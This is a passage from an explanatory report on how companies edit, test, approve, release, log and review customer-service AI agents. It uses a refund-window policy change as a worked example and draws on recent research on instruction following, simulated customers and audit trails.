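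When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them followed the first. An agent may therefore follow the general rule at the top of a long prompt instead of an exception added at the bottom. When the instructions were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% of such replies followed the first.

The refund case most resembles the tests in which a policy in the system prompt conflicted with something the model read later. Every Qwen model tested followed the policy in less than half of these conflicts, and some followed it in as few as 6%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models followed it in 63% and 76% of the conflicts in which they followed one of the instructions. So with some models, an outdated article that the search retrieves mid-conversation might override a corrected procedure. The test instructions were mostly single lines about software,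 and the study did not include the closed models that many companies use, so the results cannot predict how often a refund agent will get the window wrong. They are still a good reason to test the agent with the old article left in place.

The agent is also unlikely to warn anyone about conflicting instructions. In two-way conflicts, no more than 2.9% of the replies that followed an instruction mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that commercial models were good at detecting conflicting instructions when asked, but otherwise often carried on without mentioning them. A specialist can therefore give a model the new procedure and the related articles and ask it to find conflicts before the change goes live.

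Correcting an article that disagrees with the procedure is safer than telling the agent to follow the procedure whenever the two conflict, though that instruction may be worth adding too. Laddha and colleagues tried something similar by numbering instructions in order of priority. Letting the Qwen models reason before they answered usually helped, but none of the 14 models reliably kept even two levels in order in 95% of usable replies.

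### How many rules a model can follow at once

An agent can have too many rules even when the rules don't conflict. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays while following between 10 and 160 rules, such as including or avoiding certain words. The table gives the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
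|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Part of this collapse happens because small chances of error compound across rules. If a model follows each rule with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all *n* rules with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per rule, the chance of following all 80 is 0.95⁸⁰, or about 1.7%. The test is also harsher than customer service because every rule applied to every essay, while a refund conversation might involve ten of an agent's 80 rules. Some mistakes also matter less than others, since breaking a rule about greetings does less harm than refunding the wrong amount.

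Adding rules can also make an existing rule harder to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5, kept to a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when it was their only instruction. With five more instructions, they kept to it 20% and 2% of the time.

*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews several tests that are closer to real agents. AgentIF, from 2025, used instructions from working agent applications, and the best model followed all of them in fewer than 30% of cases. Models struggled most with tool descriptions and complicated sets of conditions, and a refund procedure has both. SEQUOR tested whether models kept to style and format requirements over 50 turns of conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one requirement and by more than 38% with several. Newer models may cope with more rules, but staff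 still have good reason to delete expired ones.

Splitting the rules into separate procedures should also help, if the platform shows the model only the procedure that matches the request. Layout seems to matter less. Eliav found no reliable advantage for bullet points, tables, prose or plain lines across the five models. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the share of rules followed, out of 80, was 11 percentage points lower in prose than in plain lines and 15 points lower in a table.

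### Adding correction rules outside the agent

The model may still fail to follow a correct procedure. *AGENT GYM* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) leaves the agent unchanged and corrects its output afterwards. The Google Cloud team wanted to shorten the usual correction process, in which an expert describes a mistake to an engineer, who interprets the description, changes the agent and sends it back for the expert to check.

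In Agent Gym, each correction rule has conditions and an action. Ordinary code checks the conditions with 21 operators, such as "equals", "contains" or a comparison of two numbers, so the same case always matches the same rules. If all the conditions hold, the action runs. The simplest action overwrites a field with a fixed value. Other actions have a language model fill in particular fields, or finish a case that the agent abandoned too early. Agent Gym keeps the agent's original output alongside the corrected version.

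The existing system processes invoices, but the refund case can show how an expert would create a rule. Suppose the agent has just refused a refund to the customer who bought headphones on 20 May.

1. The expert opens the case and explains in ordinary language that purchases before 1 June keep the 30-day window.
2. A language model reads this comment along with the case, the existing rules and the rules book, a plain-language document of the company's business rules. It drafts a rule that applies when the agent declined a refund, the purchase was before 1 June and no more than 30 days have passed.
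3. Code checks that the rule has the right format and matches the headphones case. If it doesn't match, the model loosens the conditions.
4. Code runs the rule on a sample of other cases. Suppose it also matches a clearance item bought in May, which the agent was right to refuse because clearance sales are final. The model then adds a condition that excludes clearance items.
5. The checks start again with the narrower rule, for up to three rounds. If the rule still matches cases it shouldn't, the expert sees a warning.
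6. The expert approves the rule or asks for a revision, which goes through the same checks. Before saving an approved rule, the software looks for clashes with existing rules and makes a backup so that staff can undo the change.

Because code runs the checks, the language model cannot skip them. Omran and colleagues say that this loop guarantees a correct rule. That claim is too strong because the loop tests the rule on a sample, so the rule may still match the wrong case later. The loop also tests which cases the rule applies to, but it cannot independently check whether the expert's correction is right. If the expert has misremembered the refund policy, the loop may produce a narrowly targeted rule that states the wrong policy.

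Agent Gym limits how far such a mistake can spread by separating duties. Experts can approve rules that correct particular kinds of case, but several stakeholders must approve permanent changes to the rules book or the agent's logic. Omran and colleagues add that some correction rules may need a second approval from an administrator or senior manager. Without one, the person who reports the fault also approves the fix.

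The evidence for Agent Gym is a working, publicly available invoice system with a set of software tests. Omran and colleagues do not report how much it improved invoice decisions and have not measured any gain in customer service. Timing would be a problem in customer service because, while an invoice can wait for a second layer of software to check it, a customer agent may already have refused a refund or sent the money. In the tablet case described earlier, the policy check blocked the refund only after the agent had promised it. A customer-service version would have to hold back each message and payment until the correction rules had run.

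Correction rules can also pile up, as exceptions do in a prompt. Omran and colleagues recommend moving a frequently used correction into the agent itself and then retiring the rule. Their software does not yet do this automatically or track how well each rule performs.

### Learning the workflow from what staff do

Support staff also show the rules they follow by how they handle requests. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company T-Tech that learns directly from staff.

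The software first records what support employees see and do, including the chat, the customer's details and every click. After a week or so of recording, the team trains a small language model to predict an employee's next action. The model then suggests actions to employees, who accept or correct the important ones, such as sending a message or closing a chat. A second model learns from their choices to estimate whether an employee would accept a suggestion. In the last stage, the system carries out actions it rates as safe enough and leaves the rest to an employee. A new process can reach this stage within two weeks.

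In a week-long trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, the system cut operators' active time per customer by 39%, from 227 seconds to 139. It handled 45% of sessions without an operator. Reviewers who did not know which group a chat came from found no significant difference between the groups in how correctly problems were resolved. In a larger trial against an existing scripted chatbot, the saving was only 16%, so the benefit depends heavily on the system a company already has.

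This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for Agent Gym because it comes from a controlled trial with real customers. But it does not show that learning from operators works better than writing procedures. Borovkov and colleagues did not build a rival agent with the full business process written out, because of the engineering work involved. They did compare their trained model with general models that received only a prompt. Their model chose the right tool 79% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the general models.

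With this method, the model also learns things nobody meant to teach it. The team examined 9,370 suggestions that operators had rejected and estimated that 37% were acceptable. Operators had often rejected these because they wanted softer wording or an optional extra check. Similarly, if a company's staff quietly give customers a few extra days to return items, a model trained on their work may do the same, even if this breaks company policy.

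Sudden policy changes are especially hard to make in this kind of agent. If the refund window changed from 30 to 14 days on 1 June, all the refunds recorded by that morning would follow the 30-day rule, and a policy specialist would have no written rule to edit. Borovkov and colleagues handle changes by switching off automation for the affected group of requests, collecting new examples from operators and retraining the models. Operators' everyday work influences the agent, but the people who run the training and set the thresholds control it.

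### When experts and developers work on the same agent

Most of these methods need help from developers at some point, and few researchers have observed that collaboration closely. For *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to give teaching advice. The lead researcher joined the team and recorded 70.8 hours of observation. The domain experts were teaching consultants, whose knowledge was largely unwritten, like that of experienced support staff.

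Getting that knowledge into the chatbot was harder than the developers expected. They first hoped to record real consultations, but decided against it because recording could damage trust and discourage people from taking part. They staged a few conversations instead, which produced too little usable material. Finally, they built a simulated teacher for the consultants to advise by text. Eighteen experts produced more than 130 conversations this way, but the work was tiring. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time before the problems became repetitive. The developers still had too few examples to train the model, so they generated artificial ones to bring the total to 1,000. They did not evaluate the artificial examples directly before using them.

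The experts also struggled in workshops on criteria for grading the chatbot. Some lost track of whether they were judging the chatbot or the criteria. The experts mostly made small edits to the wording because they could not immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores. An operations specialist who edits a refund procedure but cannot test it is in much the same position.

One consultant also worried about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take over part of the job. The experts were willing to help largely because they trusted their university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. Support employees may have stronger reasons to hold back if their employer hopes to employ fewer of them. Szymanski and colleagues studied one small team and stopped before the chatbot went into use, so they could not tell whether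 these difficulties made the chatbot worse.

*LLARS*, by Steigerwald, Stieler and colleagues (2026), describes a tool that addresses delayed feedback. Experts and developers edit the same prompt and see each other's changes as they type. The prompt is divided into blocks, each with its own version history. One click fills in sample data, such as a customer's email, sends the prompt to a model and displays the reply.

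Steigerwald and colleagues interviewed six experts and three developers who worked in online counselling. The experts said that trying out prompts gave them a feel for how to word a task, and that they could write prompts without outside help. People in both groups said the shared workspace had "finally enabled us to work together". The comments are encouraging, but the researchers were evaluating their own tool and did not measure whether it led to better prompts. LLARS also tests only one reply at a time, so it could miss a mistake that a refund agent makes four messages after a perfect first reply, when the customer disputes the purchase date.

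## How a change is tested, approved and released

Companies have borrowed a routine from software teams to find an agent's mistakes before customers do. Staff edit a private draft, compare it with the live version, replay past conversations and test the draft with simulated customers. Someone then approves the change and releases it to a small share of customers, keeping the old version ready in case the new one fails.

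### Private drafts and comparison with the live version

In the system described in Sierra's *Workspaces*, each team member edits a private copy of the agent, including its journeys, knowledge and tools. When an editor merges changes into the shared agent, the software points out any place that two people have edited differently. Merging also creates a snapshot, which is a fixed copy of the agent. Sierra numbers the snapshots, and staff move each one through testing environments before making it live. They can schedule a release or return to an earlier snapshot without writing code. (The newer product page, Sierra's *Agent Studio*, calls the private copies sessions.)

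Google's equivalent, CX Agent Studio, logs every change with the time, the editor's email address and the settings before and after, according to Google Cloud's *Versions*. If someone restores an older version, the software first saves any unsaved work, so staff can undo the restoration. Google Cloud also advertises conflict warnings for teams that edit together.

DevRev's *Agent Studio* describes a simpler arrangement with one draft and one live version. Publishing the draft archives the old version, and restoring an archived version creates a new draft for staff to review and publish. Because there is only one draft, if a colleague has left a half-finished refund procedure in it, anyone who publishes an urgent correction to the greeting will also release that procedure.

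A before-and-after comparison shows accidental deletions and edits, but only in what the version contains. DevRev's agent searches the current help articles, so restoring last week's agent will not restore last week's articles. The refund tool's code is also outside the version when it is stored in the company's own systems, as it often is.

Comparing the old and new text may also reveal little about how the agent will behave. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompts of two small open-weight models. In the worst case, a model that had passed 26 of 30 tests on answering from documents with proper citations passed only 9 after the change. Stricter instructions about output format made both models better at extracting data. Current agents run on much stronger models, so their performance may not drop as much, but someone reading Commey's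 edited prompt would have had little reason to expect any drop.

Gupta and colleagues, however, write that changing one step of a procedure at Nubank does not require retesting the whole prompt, because each part has its own version. Separate versions make a fault easier to trace, but the model still reads all the parts together, so it is safer to rerun all the tests when software can run them.

### Replaying past conversations

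Staff can use past conversations to test a new version of an agent. The software described in Google Cloud's *Evaluation* lets them save a conversation as a "golden" test and specify what the agent should say, or which tool it should call, at each point. The software then checks the new version against those expectations. Staff can substitute fake tool results so that a test never pays a real refund. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar method for comparing models. The new model receives exactly what the tools returned in the original case, and a report shows where its conclusions differ from the old model's.

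Replay becomes less reliable as a conversation goes on. If the new version asks a different question, the customer's recorded reply still answers the old one. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) acknowledges that its own replays keep users' messages fixed and so cannot show how people would react to different responses.

Replaying past conversations also leaves part of the refund edit untested. If the specialist tests it in May, every past conversation concerns a purchase made before 1 June, which keeps the 30-day window. Replays can show whether the new procedure still treats these customers correctly, but they can't test the 14-day rule. Each replay must set "today" to the date of the original conversation. Otherwise, a valid request from April will look too late when staff replay it in May, and the test will fail an agent that counted the days correctly.

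### Simulated customers

Staff need simulated customers to test the 14-day rule before anyone has bought anything under it. A language model plays a customer with a goal and a personality, while software makes up the results of the agent's tool calls, including orders with whatever purchase dates the tester wants. On Google's platform, staff describe the customer's goal in ordinary language and the software generates the conversations.

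Four orders test the edges of the two refund windows:

| Purchase date | Refund request | Days since purchase | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 30 June | 30 | Offer a refund |
| 31 May | 1 July | 31 | Decline |
| 1 June | 15 June | 14 | Offer a refund |
| 1 June | 16 June | 15 | Decline |

The specialist should run each case several times, because the model's answers can vary between runs. Some simulated customers should give a false purchase date or argue with the refusal. Others should ask about returning a gift while the old gift page is still in the knowledge base.

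Testing an agent with simulated tools does not test the real ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations of Nubank's card agents and notes that they do not cover the company's own systems, or those systems' delays and lasting effects. For example, a simulated refund can succeed while the real refund tool has the wrong limit.

### How well simulated customers predict real ones

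Simulated customers are usually easier to serve than people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, which was also polite about three times as often. Simulators tended to supply names and order numbers at once and to push back less. In the refund case, such a customer would rarely test the first step, where the agent has to ask for an order number and may have to ask twice.

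The people in this study were acting out written instructions, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from the simulators. Simulators are also hard to make more realistic. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The choice of customer simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), the same agent succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that tested the old version of its agent with one simulator and the new version with another could mistake such a difference for an improvement.

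Simulators also represent some groups of customers less accurately than others. In the same study, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a release test with one standard simulated customer could still miss poor service to some groups of customers.

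To decide on a release, however, a team needs to know only whether the new version is better or worse than the live one, not its exact success rate. Alcobaça and colleagues tested whether simulated conversations could rank four versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent that had already served customers. They compared 1,000 real conversations per version with 250 simulated ones, using an automated grader to score both sets. The simulator correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, but with only four versions, unrelated scores would correlate at least that strongly, positively or negatively, about a quarter of the time.

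How the simulator was built made a large difference. Nubank used Snowglobe, a product that plans a range of customers and keeps the fake tool results consistent. A simpler simulator, made by prompting a strong language model, ranked the best version last. Even Snowglobe's simulated customers talked too much. Only 22.4% used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89.0% of real customers. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which sells Snowglobe.

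Evidence from marketing is weaker still. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with the results of 67 past experiments at an online retailer. The simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, but it tended to predict success. Because most of the real effects were positive, predicting success every time might have been about as accurate.

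Training on real conversations can make simulated customers more lifelike. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on about 88,000 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company. When employees compared conversations, they could barely tell the best model's from real ones, but they easily spotted those from GPT-4o-mini, which had not been trained on the chats. The team did not test whether an agent would score the same with these simulated customers as with real ones. *CARE* (2026) describes another customer-service system, whose developers say they have not yet measured how closely their simulator matches live traffic.

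Simulation is good enough to reject a bad version, but it cannot show that a version is ready for every customer. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. To test a refund change, support staff could spend an afternoon playing the customers, since they know how real customers argue.

The main benefit of simulation is speed. Nubank's simulator produces 100 conversations in under ten minutes on average. The company took 21.2 days per version for its card-delivery agent and 4.4 days per version for that agent's successor, which was developed with simulation. The team was also more experienced by then, which may explain part of the difference.

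### Approval by risk

A company can require approval for some changes and not for others. According to *Introducing Agent Versioning* (Jiang, 2025), administrators on Decagon's platform can choose light oversight or formal approval. The table below shows how four kinds of change would be handled under the shared arrangement described earlier, in which an agent lead is responsible for results. Its rules are based on a judgement about what could go wrong, because no trial has compared them with others.

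| Change | Editor | Approver | Required test | Who can stop the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording fix, such as a kinder refusal | Support specialist | A second specialist | Automatic rerun of the standard tests | Support shift lead |
| Refund rule, such as the 14-day window | Policy specialist | Agent lead, and compliance if a coded limit changes | Replays of past requests and simulated customers on both sides of each date limit | Shift lead or engineer on call |
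| New tool that moves money | Engineer | Agent lead and security | Trial of the real tool in a sandbox, including failed and repeated calls | Shift lead, engineer on call or payments manager |
| Model change | Engineer | Agent lead | All tests on the old and new models, then a trial on a small share of traffic | Shift lead or engineer on call |

The test of repeated calls is needed because a model may call a tool again after a temporary failure or an unclear result, as Gupta and colleagues point out. If the refund tool cannot recognise the second call as a repeat, the customer receives two refunds.

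The category of an edit should depend on what it does, whatever its editor calls it. Someone softening a refusal might add "we can sometimes make an exception", which looks like a change in tone but works as a refund rule. The second specialist's main job is to notice such sentences.

While a correction is being checked, the agent keeps making the old mistake. If the correction would prevent *a* mistakes per day and the check takes *d* days, the delay results in *a* × *d* mishandled conversations. Suppose an unchecked change has a probability *p* of introducing a fault, which would cause *b* mishandled conversations per day for *t* days before anyone stopped it. A check that catches a share *c* of such faults prevents *p* × *c* × *b* × *t* mishandled conversations on average.

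Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the change, as some invented numbers show. If 40 customers a day receive the wrong opening hours, a two-day approval means 80 more wrong answers. If one correction in 50 is wrong and would stay live for two days, a perfect check prevents an average of only 1.6 wrong answers (0.02 × 40 × 2). A colleague should therefore approve the correction within minutes. For a model change, suppose the chance of a fault is 30%, the tests catch half of all faults, and a fault would spoil 500 conversations a day for two days. Testing then prevents an average of 150 spoiled conversations (0.3 × 0.5 × 500 × 2), and the delay does almost no harm if the old model is working well.

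The formula counts every mishandled conversation equally, although issuing a double refund is worse than giving a customer the wrong closing time. It also shows that when a refund rule has a known start date, approval causes no delay if the policy specialist begins two weeks early.

### Release to a small share of customers

Releasing a new version to a small share of customers tests it in a way simulation cannot, because the customers have real problems and the agent uses real tools. Nubank starts a new version on 1% to 5% of traffic and monitors satisfaction, errors, the self-service rate and handovers to staff. Google added traffic splitting in July 2026, according to Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio* (2026). Google Cloud's *Traffic splitting (A/B testing)* describes how staff choose two versions on a web page and enter percentages such as 90 and 10.

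A small release limits the damage from a fault but can take a long time to reveal a rare one. Suppose the retailer has 10,000 conversations a day and sends 1% to the new version. If a fault affects one conversation in 500, the chance that it appears in the first day's 100 conversations is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. After a week, the chance is about 75%. Someone must still recognise the fault, and a customer who has received an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it.

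### What rollback can and cannot undo

If the new version fails, rolling it back stops it from making more mistakes but does not recover refunds the agent has already paid or correct what it has told customers. To find the affected customers, staff need to know which version handled each conversation. Decagon and Google record this.

Restoring an old snapshot removes every edit made since then. A specialist who rolls back a bad refund procedure may also bring back last week's wrong opening hours. On DevRev, the restored draft doesn't take effect until someone publishes it. A shift lead who can stop a release therefore needs either permission to publish or another way to send customers to staff.

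### What still needs an engineer

Non-engineers can now do much of this work. Sierra wrote in 2025 that managing releases on its platform had previously required code. But engineers still build the tools and many of the limits. On DevRev, staff can restore an old agent from the ordinary editing screen, but they can create or change a guardrail only through the API, an interface for other software. One of DevRev's example guardrails bans refunds above $500 without escalation to a manager. A support manager would need technical help to change that amount.

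Engineers may also have to set up the tests. Alcobaça and colleagues report that most of the engineering effort in their project went into connecting the agent to realistic fake tools and keeping them consistent with the real ones. On Google's platform, anyone with access can start a traffic split, but the documented way to compare the two versions is to write an SQL query. Decagon provides charts for this comparison, so its customers are less likely to need an analyst.

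### A change that nobody in operations made

An agent's behaviour can change without anyone editing its instructions, because models fill gaps in those instructions differently. For example, Nubank's card-delivery agent stopped looking up customers' data before answering when it moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The instructions did not tell it to call its tools first. GPT-4.1 had inferred this from the context, whereas GPT-5 followed instructions more strictly.

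The fix was a directive for the agent to call its tools before writing any reply that depended on information about the particular customer. With this directive, the GPT-5 version failed less often than the GPT-4.1 version in every test category except conciseness, and it also did better with real customers.

The gap in the instructions had caused no visible fault with GPT-4.1. Comparing the old and new prompts could not have revealed it, because the text was the same. A test that checks for a tool call before the answer would catch the fault at once.

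Nubank later used such testing when Alcobaça and colleagues considered replacing GPT-5.2 with the open-weight model Qwen3.5 in the newer card agent. Simulated conversations failed a check on information retrieval 35.2% of the time, up from 2.4%. The team revised the prompt and reduced these failures before trying the model on customers.

Nubank chose when to change models, but companies cannot always do so. On 26 May 2026, Google Cloud's *CX Agent Studio release notes* (2026) announced that users still on Gemini 2.0 models would move automatically to Gemini 2.5 on or after 29 May. If the retailer had been using a Gemini 2.0 model that year, its agent could have changed three days before the new refund window began. Staff investigating strange refund answers in June would probably have blamed the new procedure.

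*AI Assurance* (2026) warns that providers do not always publish a list of changes when they update a model, and that they retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release. A company should therefore record the model's name and version with each conversation and rerun its standard tests on a schedule, even when nobody has edited anything.

Some model changes take more work than others. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that answers questions for contact-centre staff. Verint rejected two candidates that could not reliably produce the required output format, then compared the rest on correctness, speed, style and how often they declined to answer. The old prompt worked surprisingly well with the new models. The system answers from documents already supplied to it, so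 Verint had no tool-calling behaviour to preserve. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to change models the first time, and that a structured set of tests later cut this to a couple of weeks.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a much stricter rule: when a provider changes the model, the agent is suspended until it passes its tests again, with no exceptions for higher-risk agents. For a retailer, that could send thousands of customers to a support team too small to help them. Keeping the old model during testing is better if the provider allows it. If not, switching off only the refund tool would prevent mistaken refunds while the agent continues to answer simpler questions.

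### The refund edit from draft to live

The new refund procedure is unusually easy to release safely because the dates are written into it. Until 1 June, every purchase still has a 30-day window, so the old and new procedures should reach the same decision on every refund request. A release in late May can therefore reveal faults before the policy itself changes:

1. **18 May:** The policy specialist edits a private draft, replays old refund requests and runs the four date cases with simulated customers. The agent wrongly offers a refund to one customer who bought on 1 June, because its search has found the old gift page. The specialist corrects the page and runs the tests again.
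2. **20 May:** An engineer makes the refund tool's limit depend on the purchase date and tests it in a sandbox. Compliance approves the limit, and the agent lead approves the procedure and the tool together.
3. **25 May:** The company puts the new tool limit in place and releases the procedure to 5% of customers. Reviewers look for refund decisions that the old procedure would not have made.
4. **31 May:** All customers move to the new version. If the split continued into June, some people buying that day would hear that they had 30 days to return an item and others that they had 14.
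5. **16 June:** The agent can refuse a refund under the 14-day rule for the first time, because customers who bought on 1 June have now passed their limit.

A team that monitors the agent on 1 June and then moves on will miss the first real test of the rule. The May version also becomes less safe to restore as June goes on. Before 16 June, it still makes the right refund decisions, although it may tell new buyers the wrong window. From 16 June, it offers refunds that the policy no longer allows and the tool will reject. If the new procedure fails that week, the shift lead should send refund requests to staff rather than restore the May version.

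## What to record and how to review conversations

Suppose nobody changed the refund tool's old 30-day limit during the retailer's release. On 23 June, the agent refunds $80 for headphones bought on 3 June. The return window for that purchase was 14 days, so the agent should have declined. The customer has no reason to complain. A reviewer who later opens the transcript finds a polite exchange in which the customer asks to return the headphones, gives an order number and is told that the order is within the return window.

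At least three faults could have produced this text, and each needs a different repair. The live procedure may still have applied a 30-day rule to every purchase, perhaps because someone had restored an old version of the agent. The agent's search may have found an outdated help article. Or the order lookup may have returned the wrong purchase date.

### A record of the wrong refund

This invented record has the fields a reviewer needs to reconstruct the decision.

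| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation | C-20718, chat, 23 June, 10:42 |
| Transcript | Customer asks to return unwanted headphones; agent replies that the order is within the window and refunds $80 |
| Agent version | 47, live for all customers since 31 May |
| Model | Name, exact version and settings |
| Procedure in force | "Refund for an unwanted item", version 12: 14 days for purchases on or after 1 June, 30 days for earlier ones |
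| Last change to the procedure | Policy specialist added the 14-day window on 18 May; agent lead approved it on 20 May |
| Documents retrieved | "Return windows", version 9: 14 days. "Returns by post", version 3: 30 days, last edit 14 months ago |
| Order lookup | Input: order 58213. Result: bought 3 June, $80 |
| Refund tool | Input: order 58213, $80. Result: success |
| Human approval | None; required only above $200 |
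| Payment provider's record | $80 refunded on 23 June at 10:45 |

The procedure was right and the lookup returned the true purchase date, so the most likely cause is "Returns by post", which nobody corrected in May. Two other faults would have produced the same transcript. If the rule had been wrong, the procedure row would have contained a 30-day window for every purchase. If the lookup had failed, it might have returned a date in May, and the agent would have correctly applied the 30-day rule to that date.

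The rows on versions and approvals matter most when a complaint arrives late. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe an imaginary bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint reaches the risk team months later, and investigators need to know which model and instructions were live on the day of the conversation, who approved them and whether anyone had made an emergency change. Companies often have this information, but it is scattered across configuration files, release logs and email threads. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing each approval next to the technical change it covers, with the approver's name and reason.

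The log entry for every model call and tool call also needs the conversation number. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) does not count isolated calls as a record of a whole run, because nothing links them. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) add in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* that the record should include each handover to a person and what that person did. They illustrate their list with an agent that answers customers' emails, but have not tested it.

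The records in the last row come from outside the company's systems. In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a fictional trading agent to show why such records are useful. The agent puts its holding at 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement lists 2,800. In their survey, they found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. This finding is provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries.

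The record is also useful as evidence only if nobody can change it undetected. Ojewale and colleagues use a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so altering or deleting an entry breaks the chain. Someone who could rewrite the whole file could recalculate every hash, so the researchers also suggest digital signatures or an outside timestamping service. Employees who can edit the refund procedure should not have permission to edit its change history.

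A reviewer who reads only the tool calls can miss failures too. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents for a fictional bank in 3,300 simulated calls. Agents that correctly refused to act for an unverified caller would still tell the caller which identity detail was wrong, which helps an impostor. The bank's database would show nothing unusual after such a call. Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, which sells such simulations, but anyone can see the problem by reading the transcript.

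### How much a thin record hides

Companies need much less information to count failures than to explain them. For *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 test runs of agents handling tickets, documents and orders. In 216 of them, one early step picked the wrong record, every later step worked properly on that record, and a final check found the mistake. Five leading language models then tried to diagnose each run.

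With limited records, such as tool names and statuses without the results, the models could identify failed runs almost perfectly, but they found the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. With full records, they found it in 33.8% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. Hiding the choice made at each step reduced this rate to zero for all five models. The test's design partly explains this, because the faults came in pairs that looked identical once the choice was hidden. All the faults were of one general kind, so live failures may be easier or harder to trace.

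*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 220 failures from working agent systems that did research and programming tasks. Experts marked the step that decided each failure. An automated method found that step 30% of the time when given full traces, but only 17% when given just the agents' outputs, without their inputs or set-up. Newer models may improve both figures, but they cannot recover inputs that were not recorded.

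Chen and colleagues have a useful rule for deciding where a failure happened. If a later step was supposed to catch an earlier mistake and missed it, they count the later step as decisive. By this rule, the refund tool's 30-day limit was the decisive fault in the headphones case, even though the old article probably misled the model. The retailer should fix both the limit and the article.

### From the record to the cause

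Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. The old article was in the model's input on 23 June, but the error may have come from miscounting the days instead. Agents can also fail with the right rule in the input. In the tests by Devanathan and colleagues, most failures happened when the agent already had the policy it needed.

Replay can help separate these explanations. An engineer can run the conversation 20 times with the old article in place and 20 times without it, using a fake refund tool. If the agent offers the refund in 14 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, the article almost certainly caused the offer. If the counts are nine and eight, the reviewer should look for another cause. A single replay proves little. Ren and colleagues cite a test in which leading models made the same decision on identical inputs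 only 50% to 96% of the time.

The food-delivery company Meituan uses a similar method for its customer agent. According to *CARE*, the team varies the model, the procedure and the tools separately where it can, and labels the cause unknown if it cannot isolate one. It uses only the model's own errors for training, so that the model does not learn to work around a broken tool. The table adapts this sorting to the retailer and also draws on two other papers. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a customer-support team that separates gaps in documents, tool data and service rules. *SkillForge* (2026) separates outdated knowledge from misuse of tools.

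| Cause | What the reviewer finds | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad or missing rule | The procedure in force has the wrong window or omits the case | Policy specialist |
| Stale article | A retrieved page contradicts the procedure | Knowledge manager |
| Tool fault | The tool returned wrong, incomplete or no data | Engineer |
| Model error | Rule, articles and data were right, and the error recurs on replay | Engineer, with the procedure's writer |
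| Review error | The agent was right under the policy in force that day | Lead reviewer, who corrects the label |

The last row is easy to forget after a policy change. A refund on 10 June for headphones bought on 20 May looks wrong under the 14-day rule, but it was correct because the purchase kept its 30-day window. The Meituan team judges every conversation by the policy in force when it took place.

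### The agent's own explanation

The agent's own explanation of why it paid the refund, perhaps that company policy allows 30 days, is usually fluent but is not a reliable account of what caused the decision. The same is true of the reasoning text a model writes before it acts, which some platforms store. Both can suggest where to look.

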